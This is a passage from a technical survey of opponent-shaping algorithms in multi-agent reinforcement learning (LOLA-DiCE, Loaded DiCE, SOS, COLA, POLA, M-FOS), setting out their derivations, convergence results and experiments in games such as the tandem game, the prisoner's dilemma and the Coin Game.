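DiCE, short for "Infinitely Differentiable Monte Carlo Estimator", solves this with a multiplier for each round:

$$m_t = \exp\left(\tau_t - \mathrm{stop}(\tau_t)\right), \qquad \tau_t = \sum_{l \le t}\left(\log \pi^1(a^1_l \mid s_l) + \log \pi^2(a^2_l \mid s_l)\right).$$

The software treats any quantity inside "stop" as constant when it differentiates. The two terms in the exponent are equal, so mₜ is always 1, and multiplying a reward by it leaves the reward unchanged. But the derivative of mₜ is mₜ times the sum of the scores up to round t. Because mₜ appears in its own derivative, the software can differentiate it as often as needed. Player 2's objective becomes the sum of γᵗ mₜ r²ₜ. Differentiating this sum with respect to θ² and then θ¹ gives exactly LOLA's hand-derived estimator.

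In the DiCE experiments, Foerster and colleagues compared such estimates with exact derivatives in the prisoner's dilemma. With 100,000 samples, the correlation was 0.999 for the gradient and 0.97 for the second derivatives. They also trained LOLA-DiCE players with batches of 64 games of 150 rounds each. These players learned to cooperate, while the original LOLA, which had used batches of about 4,000, did not learn stably with 64. The comparison covers only five runs, and the improvement could come from either the new estimator or another change in LOLA-DiCE, which replaces the Taylor expansion with new games against the updated opponent.

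Small batches are not always enough to estimate the imagined step. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that LOLA failed with batches of 128 games for this step and succeeded with 1,024. It attributes part of the problem to what it calls compositional bias. V¹ is usually a curved function of θ², so even if player 1's estimate of player 2's next step is right on average, overestimates and underestimates do not cancel out in player 1's return. The final update is then wrong on average as well as noisy. Estimating the imagined step partly from games played with other policies reduced the problem and improved LOLA's performance, so reusing games may work better for imagined steps than it did for player 1's own steps.

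DiCE produces the right second derivatives on average but does little about their noise. It allows a baseline, but each baseline term involves the choices of a single moment, while most of the noise comes from products of scores from different moments. Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster (2019), in *Loaded DiCE*, rearranged the objective to fix this. They replaced each reward with the difference between two successive returns and regrouped the sum. They could then put an advantage Aₜ, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour, in place of the return:

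$$\sum_t \gamma^t \left(m_t - m_{t-1}\right) A_t.$$

With an exact advantage, derivatives of every order are still correct on average. In the example with a constant reward, the advantage is zero and the noise disappears. The difference mₜ − mₜ₋₁ also leaves fewer products of scores. In round 50, the original estimator has 50 × 50 = 2,500 products, while Loaded DiCE keeps only the 99 that include at least one score from that round.

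In practice, players have to learn the value estimates behind the advantage, and errors in those estimates bias the result. Farquhar and colleagues also added a discount factor λ that shrinks the scores of earlier actions. The estimator stays unbiased at λ = 1, and lower values reduce noise but add bias. On two simulated robot-control tasks, λ = 1 was too noisy, and on one of them a low but nonzero value gave noticeably faster learning.

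Those tasks had only one learner, and a low λ is riskier in opponent shaping. Reciprocity links player 2's move in one round to player 1's reply in the next, and Loaded DiCE multiplies the product of those two moves' scores by λ. At λ = 0, only the products of scores from simultaneous moves remain, so the estimate no longer captures the effect of replying to the other player's last move.

Zhao and colleagues used Loaded DiCE in all their experiments with sampled play. Simpler estimators were also too noisy for LOQA, which involves no imagined updates, so Aghajohari and colleagues adopted Loaded DiCE for it.

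### What player 1 has to know

Better estimators do not reduce the information player 1 needs. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) describes LOLA and similar methods as requiring "white-box access", meaning that player 1 can look inside player 2's learning algorithm. Player 1 must know player 2's rewards and learning rule, and the rule must be differentiable. If player 2 tried random changes and kept the ones that worked, player 1 would have no gradient step to differentiate.

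Player 1 can fit a model of player 2's policy instead of reading its parameters. To simulate new games, player 1 must also know how the environment responds to moves that nobody has made yet. Zhao and colleagues gave their players the exact rules of the game, but suggest that a learned model of the environment could replace those rules. In their experiments, player 1 also had to estimate player 2's expected future rewards, which required training a second network on player 2's rewards. Each fitted model requires more data and can add errors.

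### Imagining a player who imagines you

Player 1 could avoid mistaking another LOLA player for a naive learner by assuming that player 2 also uses LOLA. Foerster and colleagues call this second-order LOLA. The imagined update now contains second derivatives, so differentiating through it requires third derivatives. If player 2 also switches to second-order LOLA, player 1's assumption is wrong again, and correcting it would require fourth derivatives. Player 1 always models an opponent one level below itself, no matter how many levels it adds.

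Each level makes the estimates noisier. Third derivatives involve products of three sums of scores, so in the example above the variance grows roughly with the cube of the game's length. Each level also requires more simulated batches. With K = 2, an update takes three batches if player 1 imagines a naive learner. If it imagines a LOLA player, each of the two imagined updates takes three batches, for a total of seven. The next level takes 15.

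Second-order LOLA needs third derivatives, which Foerster and colleagues considered too noisy to estimate from play, so they tested it only with exact gradients, in the prisoner's dilemma. Two ordinary LOLA players each earned −1.04 per round. When one of them switched to second-order LOLA, it earned −1.17 and the other earned −1.14. Against a naive learner, second-order LOLA earned −1.46, compared with −1.28 for ordinary LOLA. In this game, the extra level of reasoning took more computation and lowered the player's return.

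### How far unrolling has gone

DiCE allows any number of imagined steps in principle, but experiments with sampled play have used few. Zhao and colleagues used two in most cases and four in the Coin Game with opponent modelling. Using more than four there did not make reciprocity more consistent, and they suspect the smaller batches were the reason. With exact gradients in the memory-one prisoner's dilemma, they could use 100 to 200 steps.

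Meta-MAPG, from *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), uses longer chains of updates but does the heavy computation in advance. Player 1 trains against a range of sample opponents. With each one, it plays a batch of games, both players make an ordinary learning update, and the process repeats several times. Player 1 then adjusts its starting parameters to raise its returns over the whole sequence, differentiating through its own updates as well as the opponent's. A sequence of L steps takes about L batches for every sample opponent, and player 1 repeats the procedure until its starting parameters converge. When it meets a real opponent, it makes only ordinary updates from those parameters.

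Lu and colleagues report that Meta-MAPG works for sequences of only seven updates in the prisoner's dilemma. To compare methods over 100 updates, they built a variant that uses the exact formula for the returns, and it worked for all 100. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap between sampled and exact gradients. Both results suggest that the noise and memory use of sampled play limit the number of updates more than differentiation itself does.

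Lu and colleagues left LOLA-DiCE and Meta-MAPG out of their Coin Game experiments, citing an earlier study in which neither method achieved significant results even in a simplified, fully cooperative version of the game.

### What later methods give up instead

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) divides shaping methods into two families. In the first, which includes LOLA, a player builds the other player's update into its own learning rule. In the second, a player learns from experience how its behaviour changes its opponents over many episodes. The second family includes M-FOS, by Lu and colleagues, and SHAPER, which simplifies M-FOS to a single recurrent network.

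Other methods use a differentiable model of the opponent without simulating its gradient steps. Best Response Shaping differentiates through a network that approximates the opponent's best response. Aghajohari and colleagues name it as the inspiration for LOQA, which differentiates through estimates of the opponent's returns and needs about as much computation as REINFORCE. Advantage Alignment, which *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies, adds the other players' advantages to an ordinary policy gradient. Sane and colleagues' belief-based method still unrolls several steps, but through the opponent's beliefs instead of its network parameters.

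| Method | What it removes | What it requires instead |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA-DiCE | The hand-derived estimator and the limit of one imagined step | K + 1 batches per update and memory for K steps |
| POLA | Much of the dependence on how a network represents its policy | M(K + 1) batches per update |
| Meta-MAPG | Differentiation while facing the real opponent | Advance training on sequences of updates with many sample opponents |
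| Belief-based shaping | Derivatives through the opponent's network parameters | A differentiable model of how the opponent's beliefs change |
| M-FOS | Derivatives through the opponent's learning, and knowledge of its rewards and learning rule | Many complete lifetimes of play against learning opponents |
| SHAPER | M-FOS's separate network for steering the policy | Many lifetimes of play, and a memory that persists between episodes |
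| Best Response Shaping | Imagined gradient steps | A trained network that approximates the opponent's best response |
| LOQA | Imagined gradient steps and second derivatives | Estimates of the opponent's action values, and the assumption that it acts on them |
| Advantage Alignment | Imagined gradient steps, and LOQA's restriction to discrete actions | Estimates of every other player's advantages |

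## What goes wrong when the imagined learner differs from the real one?

A LOLA player models its opponent as a naive learner that takes a step of size η from parameters the player knows. The real opponent may be using LOLA too, or may have a network that turns the same gradient step into different behaviour. These errors did little harm in the memory-one prisoner's dilemma, but in other games they can leave both players worse off than naive learners or prevent LOLA players from learning reciprocity. Stable Opponent Shaping, COLA and POLA, proposed between 2018 and 2022, each address a different part of the problem.

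### The tandem game

Letcher and colleagues constructed a game in which two LOLA players do worse than two naive learners. Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle, facing opposite directions. Player 1 pedals with force x and player 2 with force y, and a negative number means pedalling backwards. Their losses, which are returns with the sign reversed, are

$$L^1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L^2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y.$$

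Because the riders face opposite ways, they work together only if one pedals backwards while the other pedals forwards, so that x + y is close to zero. The squared term penalises both riders when x + y is far from zero. But each rider also prefers to pedal forwards, which the second term represents.

Let s = x + y. Each naive learner's gradient is 2(1 − s), so the pair settles wherever s = 1. The total loss, 2s² − 2s, is 0 there.

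A LOLA player also considers how its own force affects the other's next step. If player 1 raises x by 1, player 2's gradient falls by 2, so a naive player 2 would ease off. That would benefit player 1 whenever s is positive, and LOLA's shaping term is therefore +4ηs. The anticipation term is −4η(1 − s). If both players use LOLA with both terms, they come to rest where

$$2(1-s) - 4\eta(1-s) + 4\eta s = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{1-2\eta}{1-4\eta}.$$

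With η = 0.1, this gives s = 4/3 and a total loss of 8/9. Each player pushes harder because it expects the other to give way, so both push too hard. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

The expectation would be correct if the other player were naive. Suppose player 1 uses LOLA with η = 0.1, player 2 is naive, and both take steps of the same size. Then s stays at 1.125 while x keeps rising and y keeps falling. Player 1's loss falls without limit, while player 2's loss rises. LOLA therefore exploits a naive learner but harms both players when both use it.

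The harm grows quickly with η. At η = 0.2, the pair settles at s = 3 with a total loss of 12, and from η = 0.25 upwards it never settles. In 300 training runs at η = 0.1, Letcher and colleagues measured an average loss of 4/9 per player, matching the formula. Qiao, Hu and colleagues reran the game in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) and found a loss of about 1.31 per player for LOLA, which the formula gives at η = 0.15. A very small η would avoid most of the loss but also weaken the shaping term that leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

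### Stable Opponent Shaping

A fixed point of a game is a setting of the parameters where every player's naive gradient is zero. In the tandem game, the fixed points are all the points with s = 1. The anticipation term is zero at a fixed point because it is a multiple of the other player's gradient. The shaping term generally isn't zero, so it pushes LOLA players away from fixed points. LookAhead, which has no shaping term, stays at fixed points but mostly defects in the prisoner's dilemma.

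Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), by Letcher and colleagues, blends the two. Let g₀ be a single vector that contains both players' LookAhead gradients, and S a vector of their shaping terms, including the factor η. SOS follows

$$g_0 + p\,S, \qquad 0 \le p \le 1.$$

With p = 0 this is LookAhead, and with p = 1 it is LOLA. SOS recalculates p before every update, as the smaller of two values:

- **p₁ limits conflict with LookAhead.** It is 1 if S and g₀ broadly agree, meaning that their inner product S·g₀ is not negative. Otherwise it is a‖g₀‖²/|S·g₀|, or 1 if that is smaller, where a is a constant between 0 and 1. The blended step then always keeps at least a share 1 − a of LookAhead's progress in its own direction.
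- **p₂ turns off shaping near fixed points.** It equals the squared length of the players' combined naive gradient if that length is below a constant b, and 1 otherwise.

If two SOS players start at LOLA's resting point in the tandem game, s = 4/3, with η = 0.1 and a = b = 0.5, each player's LookAhead gradient is −0.53 and its shaping term is +0.53. These terms cancel, so a LOLA player would stay put. SOS sets p to 0.5, which leaves a gradient of −0.27, so s falls. As s approaches 1, p falls to zero and the players settle at s = 1. In the 300 runs by Letcher and colleagues, SOS players had an average loss of 0.

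SOS also matched LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma. Over 300 runs with η = 1, most SOS players learned tit-for-tat and lost about 1 per round. Letcher and colleagues reduced b to 0.1 for these runs because mutual defection is also a fixed point, and with a larger b the players might lose their shaping term before they moved away from it.

The formal guarantees concern *stable* fixed points. Let H be the matrix that describes how each player's loss gradient changes with every player's parameters. A fixed point is stable if H is positive semidefinite there, meaning that vᵀHv is never negative for any direction v. It is a strict saddle if H has an eigenvalue with a negative real part. Letcher and colleagues assume losses that are three times continuously differentiable, an invertible H at stable fixed points, and a sufficiently small step size, which they use for both real and imagined updates.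 They then prove three things:

1. If the players start close enough to a stable fixed point, SOS converges to it.
2. If SOS converges at all, it converges to a fixed point of the game.
3. If the players start at random near a strict saddle, the probability that SOS converges to it is zero.

These results hold for any a and b between 0 and 1, but they do not guarantee that SOS converges from every starting point. They also do not strictly cover convergence in the tandem game, because its stable fixed points form a line, which makes H non-invertible. The evidence for convergence in that game comes from the experiments and from direct calculation, which shows that s moves towards 1 from either side.

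A stable outcome can also be worse for both players than another outcome. Qiao and colleagues point out that if both tandem riders pedal with a force of 1/4, each has a loss of −0.25, which is better for both than sharing the loss equally at s = 1. SOS players don't stay there because each can gain by pushing harder. Qiao and colleagues also tested the Stag Hunt, where two hunters earn 4 each if they hunt a stag together and 1 each if both hunt hares. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets −10. SOS and LOLA players both averaged 0.90, close to the payoff for hunting hares.

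Qiao and colleagues instead propose that each player add a multiple of the other's loss to its own and adjust the multiple during learning. Two such players each reach a loss of −0.25 in the tandem game. Against a LOLA player, however, a player using this method learns to give weight to its opponent's loss, and the opponent exploits this, much like what happens to the players trained on summed rewards in Trust-and-Split.

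### Higher-order LOLA

SOS limits the damage from a false assumption without correcting it, since each player still imagines a naive opponent. Higher-order LOLA, which extends second-order LOLA to any number of levels, tries to correct it. Write h¹ₙ and h²ₙ for the two players' updates at order n. Order 0 is naive learning, and every later order responds to the one before:

$$h^1_{n+1} = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2 + h^2_n), \qquad h^2_{n+1} = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1 + h^1_n,\ \theta^2).$$

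Order 1 is LOLA without the Taylor expansion. If the updates approach a limit as n grows, adding another level at that limit changes nothing, so two players who both use it predict each other correctly. *COLA* calls the limit infinite-order LOLA and proves that it is consistent in this sense if the derivatives of the updates also converge.

LOLA's updates don't always converge as the order increases. In the tandem game with η = 1, starting from x = y = 0, the naive update for each player is 2. LOLA's is 6, and the next two orders give 14 and 30. At each order, each player predicts a larger update from the other and responds with a larger one of its own.

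Working through the recursion for this game shows that it converges only if η is below 3/8. Measurements in *COLA* fit that threshold. They compare each update with the one that would be right if the opponent used the same rule, and average the squared mismatch over 1,000 parameter settings:

| η | LOLA | Sixth-order LOLA | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.000002 | below 10⁻¹² |
| 0.3 | 2.61 | 0.66 | below 10⁻¹² |
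| 0.5 | 12.81 | 12.35 | below 10⁻¹² |
| 1.0 | 128 | 131,072 | below 10⁻¹² |

### COLA's consistency equations

COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, skips the sequence and looks directly for a pair of update rules that predict each other. Each rule is a function f that takes both players' parameters and returns one player's update. The rules are consistent if, for all θ¹ and θ²,

$$f^1 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2 + f^2), \qquad f^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1 + f^1,\ \theta^2).$$

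Player 1's gradient passes through f² because player 2's update depends on θ¹. Player 1 therefore still shapes player 2, but now accounts for player 2's own shaping.

In most games nobody has a formula for f¹ and f², so COLA represents each with a small neural network. To train the networks, the program draws random pairs (θ¹, θ²) from a chosen region, evaluates both sides of the equations for each pair, and adjusts the networks to reduce the difference. In games whose parameters are the log-odds of an action, the region runs from −7 to 7, which covers nearly all probabilities, and each network has three layers of 16 units. Training needs only second derivatives, which avoids the growing amount of computation that higher orders require. The trained networks then supply the updates for training the players.

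*COLA* proves that Competitive Gradient Descent, a method by Florian Schäfer and Anima Anandkumar, reproduces higher-order LookAhead as a series. The method therefore has no shaping term, and it converges to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Schäfer and Anandkumar had claimed that the series reproduces higher-order LOLA, which would have given a formula for LOLA's limit.

### Does consistency cure the instability?

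Letcher had suggested that LOLA fails to stay at stable fixed points because its players misjudge each other. *COLA*, of which Letcher is a co-author, disproves this with the tandem game. At η = 1, the consistency equations have at least two solutions, with both players using the same rule:

$$f = -2(s+1) \qquad\text{or}\qquad f = -\tfrac{1}{2}(s-2).$$

At the stable fixed points, where s = 1, these rules give updates of −4 and +0.5, so neither keeps the players there. The second rule moves them to s = 2 in one step, where the total loss is 4. *COLA* also proves that no linear consistent solution can preserve more than one of the game's infinitely many stable fixed points, whatever the value of η.

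At η = 0.1, higher-order LOLA does converge, so the rules can be compared by calculating where each pair of players comes to rest:

| Rule used by both players, η = 0.1 | s at rest | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning, LookAhead or SOS | 1 | 0 |
| Infinite-order LOLA (consistent) | 1.17 | 0.40 |
| LOLA without the anticipation term (the 2017 rule) | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| LOLA without the Taylor expansion | 1.31 | 0.82 |
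| LOLA with the anticipation term | 1.33 | 0.89 |

Correct prediction removes about half of the loss. The rest remains because each player really can influence the other. At s = 1.17, player 1's immediate gradient is −0.34, which favours easing off. But under the consistent rule, player 2 pushes harder when player 1 eases off, which adds +0.34. The two terms cancel, so neither player moves, although both would gain if they eased off together.

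The consistency equations also retain a timing error that Letcher and colleagues identified in LOLA. Player 1 assumes that player 2's next update will respond to the parameters player 1 is about to choose, but when both update simultaneously, player 2 has seen only player 1's current parameters.

Consistency does help when η is large. In the zero-sum game with returns xy and −xy, *COLA* proves that LOLA and SOS players keep moving away from the equilibrium if their real and assumed step sizes are both above 1. The linear consistent solution converges for every step size, and faster for larger ones. When both step sizes are 2, each LOLA update multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by about 7.3, while the consistent update multiplies it by 0.25. This doesn't contradict the guarantees for SOS, which require small steps.

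COLA showed a similar advantage in experiments. In single-round matching pennies with η = 10, COLA players converged and most LOLA and SOS players did not. In Hutter's ultimatum game, only COLA consistently reached the equal split at high η, while every method reached the unequal split at low η. *COLA* also tested Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and lose 100 each if neither swerves. At high η, SOS players and LOLA players who used the Taylor expansion crashed. COLA players swerved, but so did LOLA players who skipped the expansion, so avoiding a crash did not require consistency.

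In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, COLA had no clear advantage over LOLA. At η = 0.03, all the methods defected. At η = 1, COLA players earned close to the maximum total return. Their policies resembled a noisier tit-for-tat, though they are not classed as tit-for-tat in the paper's introduction. COLA's fitted rules were also not fully consistent in this game, with a mismatch of 1.06, compared with 381 for fourth-order LOLA.

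None of these games has more than five parameters per player. With neural-network policies, f¹ and f² would have to take every weight of both networks as input and be accurate over a vast range of weights. *COLA* leaves larger games to future work, along with the question of whether the equations always have a solution.

### The same policy with different weights

Two players with identical behaviour can learn differently under the same learning rule if their policies are parameterised differently. Suppose one player's parameter is w, the log-odds of cooperating in some state, and a gradient step raises w by 0.1. The other player's parameter is u, where w = 3u. The gradient with respect to u is three times as large, and each unit of u moves w by three, so a step with the same learning rate raises w by 0.9. A change of parameters that stretches some directions more than others can also change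 the direction of the step.

The result of any gradient method can depend on how the policy is parameterized, but for LOLA this can determine whether the players learn to cooperate. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this in the prisoner's dilemma with memory-one policies, which normally have a separate log-odds parameter for each of the five states. They changed the parameters so that raising the one for CD, where the player cooperated and the other defected, also lowered the log-odds in each of the other four states by twice as much. Players could still express the same policies as before. LOLA players always found tit-for-tat with the usual parameters but never with the new ones. Instead, they learned to cooperate with a probability of about 0.96 after CD and to defect in all other states, so they remained in mutual defection.

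The problem is worse with opponent modelling, where the player has to choose a parameterisation for its model and LOLA's update depends on that choice.

### POLA's proximal objective

Proximal LOLA, or POLA, measures the size of an update by how much it changes a player's behaviour instead of its weights. The idea comes from another way of writing an ordinary gradient step. Moving from θ to θ + δ∇V is the same as choosing the point ϑ that maximises

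$$V(\theta) + \nabla V(\theta)^\top(\vartheta - \theta) - \frac{1}{2\delta}\lVert\vartheta - \theta\rVert^2.$$

The first two terms are a straight-line approximation of the return, and the last is a penalty for moving far. Optimisation researchers call such a penalised step "proximal". POLA uses the return itself in place of the approximation. Its penalty is D(π‖π′), a measure of the difference between the old and new policies. Player 1 chooses

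$$\theta^{1\prime} = \arg\max_{\vartheta^1}\ \left[V^1\left(\vartheta^1, \theta^{2\prime}(\vartheta^1)\right) - \beta_{\text{out}}\,D\left(\pi_{\theta^1}\,\Vert\,\pi_{\vartheta^1}\right)\right],$$

where player 2's imagined response is

$$\theta^{2\prime}(\vartheta^1) = \arg\max_{\vartheta^2}\ \left[V^2(\vartheta^1, \vartheta^2) - \beta_{\text{in}}\,D\left(\pi_{\theta^2}\,\Vert\,\pi_{\vartheta^2}\right)\right].$$

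The constants β_out and β_in control how far each policy may move. Zhao and colleagues define D as the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over states. In each state, the divergence is the sum over actions of π(a) log(π(a)/π′(a)), which is zero only if the two policies assign the same probabilities. Replacing both returns with linear approximations and both penalties with squared distances between parameters turns POLA back into LOLA.

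Zhao and colleagues prove that the exact POLA update is invariant to parameterisation. If two pairs of players have the same policies but different weights, the update gives both pairs the same new policies. This is because returns and divergences depend only on policies, so both pairs solve the same maximisation problem and reach the same solution.

The theorem assumes that each maximum is unique. Neural networks strictly violate this because many settings of the weights produce the same policy, but these duplicates are harmless here. A tie between two different policies would matter more, because player 1's return could depend on which one player 2 chose. Zhao and colleagues say that non-uniqueness causes no trouble in practice, where gradient steps replace exact maximisation. But gradient steps also reintroduce some dependence on the weights.

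Zhao and colleagues developed two practical versions of POLA. One of them, Outer POLA, is for games whose returns can be calculated with a formula. Like LOLA, it simulates a single ordinary gradient step by player 2. It repeatedly adjusts player 1's policy until the penalised objective stops improving. This makes player 1's own update nearly invariant, but the simulated step still depends on player 2's weights.

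**POLA-DiCE** is for sampled play. It approximates player 2's maximisation with K penalised gradient steps and player 1's with M. For each of player 1's steps, it differentiates through the K steps. With M = 1 and no penalties, it is the same as LOLA-DiCE. More steps bring it closer to the theorem's exact update. Zhao and colleagues found that its results depended little on β_out but were sensitive to β_in and the size of the imagined steps.

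### POLA in the prisoner's dilemma

Zhao and colleagues compared outer POLA and LOLA in the memory-one prisoner's dilemma. They ran each setting 20 times, using the best step sizes they could find. The table gives the average probabilities of cooperation when the rewards are equivalent to the usual ones. "Transformed" refers to the altered parameters described above.

| Method and policy | p(start) | p(CC) | p(CD) | p(DC) | p(DD) |
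|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, usual parameters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, transformed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Outer POLA, usual parameters | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Outer POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Outer POLA, transformed | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

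With the usual parameters, LOLA learned perfect tit-for-tat and POLA did slightly worse. POLA did better in the other two settings, where its players maintained mutual cooperation and LOLA's mostly didn't. But POLA's results still vary with the parameterisation. Its neural-network players cooperated 45% of the time after the other player had exploited them, which is considerably more lenient than tit-for-tat, though Zhao and colleagues' criterion for finding tit-for-tat allows up to 65%.

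The size of the gap also depends on the reward for cooperating. When Zhao and colleagues raised it, LOLA's neural-network players cooperated 97% of the time after mutual cooperation. When they lowered it so that a cooperating player gave up about 82% of what the other player gained, that figure fell to 3%, while POLA's stayed at 100%. With the transformed parameters, however, POLA cooperated only 60% of the time in the opening round at this lower reward.

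In a separate test, players represented their own policies in the usual way but used different representations to model their opponents. LOLA still learned reciprocity with a neural-network model, but failed with a transformed model, cooperating 23% of the time after mutual cooperation. POLA succeeded with all the models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that LOLA still worked with the neural-network model because the imagined step usually moves towards defection in every state, however the model represents the policy. Player 1 has to discover reciprocity through its own update, which is a more delicate process.

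In the next experiment, the players used recurrent networks that remember the whole game and trained on sampled play, with 10 runs per method. LOLA-DiCE players sometimes learned reciprocity but often learned to defect. POLA-DiCE players almost always cooperated with each other and came close to the maximum reward in this version of the game, 1/3 per round. Against a program that always defects, they earned close to 0, the most any player can get against it. Players that had to model their opponents did about as well.

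### POLA in the Coin Game

In the Coin Game, POLA-DiCE players scored close to the cooperative maximum of 1/3 of a point per time step. LOLA-DiCE players quickly learned to take every coin, which gives an expected score of 0, and their later training was very unstable. Zhao and colleagues got similar results with eight sizes for LOLA's imagined step, from 0.001 to 0.2, so a poorly chosen step size is unlikely to explain the difference. POLA players who modelled their opponents also learned to cooperate, though somewhat less.

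These results look inconsistent with the original LOLA experiments, where players collected their own colour about 80% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found a bug in the original version of the game that always gave the coin to the red player when both players reached it together. They say the bug makes the earlier results impossible to reproduce. Their experiments also differed in using LOLA-DiCE, shorter games and larger recurrent networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bug.

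Zhao and colleagues also tested for reciprocity, which the original experiments had not done. They paired the trained players with a program that always takes the shortest path to the coin, whatever its colour. POLA players responded by defecting and scored close to 0, the best possible result, so they had not simply learned to leave the other player's coins alone. But the program was fixed and did not search for weaknesses. Later work on Best Response Shaping found that an opponent using tree search could exploit POLA players.

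POLA doesn't fix the inconsistency, because each player still imagines an opponent that doesn't shape. COLA and SOS still depend on the parameterisation. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining the methods but don't test a combination. Lee and colleagues note that all three methods still need the same inside knowledge of the opponent that LOLA does.

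## Can a player learn to shape others without differentiating their updates?

A player can learn to shape others by trial and error if it can practise on many opponents and watch each one learn. In Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), by Lu and colleagues, the opponent takes real learning steps instead of imagined ones, and the shaper adjusts its behaviour according to its total reward across those steps. The method is "model-free" because the shaper has no model of how the opponent learns. It needs no second derivatives, but it does need many complete learning histories.

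### The meta-game

M-FOS treats the learning process as a meta-game in which each step is a whole episode of the original game. The state is both players' current policies, θ¹ and θ². Player 1's action is its policy for the next episode, and its reward is its return from that episode. Player 2 updates its policy with its own learning algorithm, and player 1 treats this update as part of the environment's response.

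Player 1 chooses its policies with a meta-policy μ, a neural network with weights ψ. Training searches for the weights that maximise player 1's total return over T episodes:

$$J(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{T} V^1(\theta^1_k, \theta^2_k)\right], \qquad \theta^1_{k+1} \sim \mu_\psi(\cdot \mid \theta^1_k, \theta^2_k).$$

Such a sequence of episodes is a lifetime. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Lu and colleagues used lifetimes of 100 episodes, which proceed as follows:

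1. Both players start with random memory-one policies.
2. They play an episode. In this game, a formula gives their returns directly.
3. Player 2 takes a gradient step to increase its own return.
4. At the same time, the meta-policy reads both players' five cooperation probabilities and outputs five new ones for player 1.
5. The players repeat steps 2 to 4 until the lifetime ends.
6. The training algorithm adjusts ψ to make high total returns more likely, and player 1 begins a new lifetime against a fresh opponent.

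The earlier example with two numbers shows what an ideal meta-policy would do. If player 1 raises x by 1 in a single episode, the resulting increases in y over the next n episodes add up to 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ, where η is player 2's actual step size. With n episodes left and no discounting between them, player 1's best choice is therefore the x that a LOLA player would reach by looking ahead n updates. At η = 0.1, x stays within 5% of its long-run optimum of 2 for the first 71 of 100 episodes. It then falls to 0 in the last episode, when player 1 has no future learning left to influence. M-FOS doesn't need η as an input, but it has to learn these choices by training against opponents that learn at that speed.

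### From derivatives to samples

Lu and colleagues trained the meta-policy in two ways. One was a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to the network's weights and keeps the version that earns the most. The other was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move a policy. PPO builds on the score-function estimator, which here works one level up:

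$$\nabla_\psi J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k (G_k - b)\,\nabla_\psi \log \mu_\psi(\theta^1_{k+1} \mid \theta^1_k, \theta^2_k)\right].$$

G is player 1's total return from the next episode to the end of the lifetime, and b is a baseline. The actions are now whole policies, which training makes more or less likely. Training needs derivatives only of player 1's own meta-policy. Player 2's learning affects G, but M-FOS does not differentiate it, so the method also works with learning rules that have no derivatives.

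A player that doesn't differentiate the others' updates must first train on many learning histories, which a LOLA player does not need. When Lee and colleagues reproduced M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma, they trained it for 1,024 updates with 4,096 lifetimes each. At 100 episodes per lifetime, that is about 419 million episodes, each followed by a learning step of player 2. These episodes take little compute because the returns can be calculated with the formula, but in larger games the players would have to play them out.

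Although M-FOS doesn't use player 2's rewards or learning rule, in the matrix games it receives player 2's exact policy after every episode. It can treat player 2's learning algorithm as a black box, but it must be able to restart that algorithm millions of times, which a real competitor is unlikely to allow. In practice, player 1 has to train against stand-ins and rely on real opponents learning in a similar way.

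### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

Lu and colleagues report the better result of the two training methods for each opponent. The table lists M-FOS's return per round first. M-MAML is their variant of Meta-MAPG that uses exact gradients.

| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with the genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.75, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
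| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |

Against the same naive learner, LOLA earned −1.30 and its opponent earned −1.52. M-FOS earned much more than LOLA, at the opponent's expense. It earned 1.63 more than the naive learner, which means that it defected while its opponent cooperated in at least 54% of rounds, weighted by the discount factor.

The naive learner's score of −2.14 is below the −2 of mutual defection. Always defecting guarantees at least −2 in every round, so the naive learner would have done better by defecting from the start and never learning. M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until its opponent cooperates. It then alternates between plain defection and a policy close to extortion, under which cooperation is still the opponent's best reply even though M-FOS takes the larger share of the gains. The naive learner takes each small step in response to the policy it has just faced,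 but M-FOS has already changed its policy by the time that step takes effect.

Lu and colleagues tested how much depends on this delay by training M-FOS against an opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy in advance and takes 1,000 gradient steps towards the best response before playing. M-FOS still earned −0.71, more than it could get from mutual cooperation. It therefore keeps most of its advantage against an opponent that responds almost perfectly to each policy.

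Two other groups obtained similar results against naive learners. Lee and colleagues measured about −0.47 for M-FOS and −2.17 for the naive learner in two runs. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, trained 30 M-FOS models with the original code and got −0.56 and −2.02. The standard error of the naive learner's −2.02 is 0.06, so those runs confirm that M-FOS exploits the naive learner but don't establish on their own that the naive learner falls below −2.

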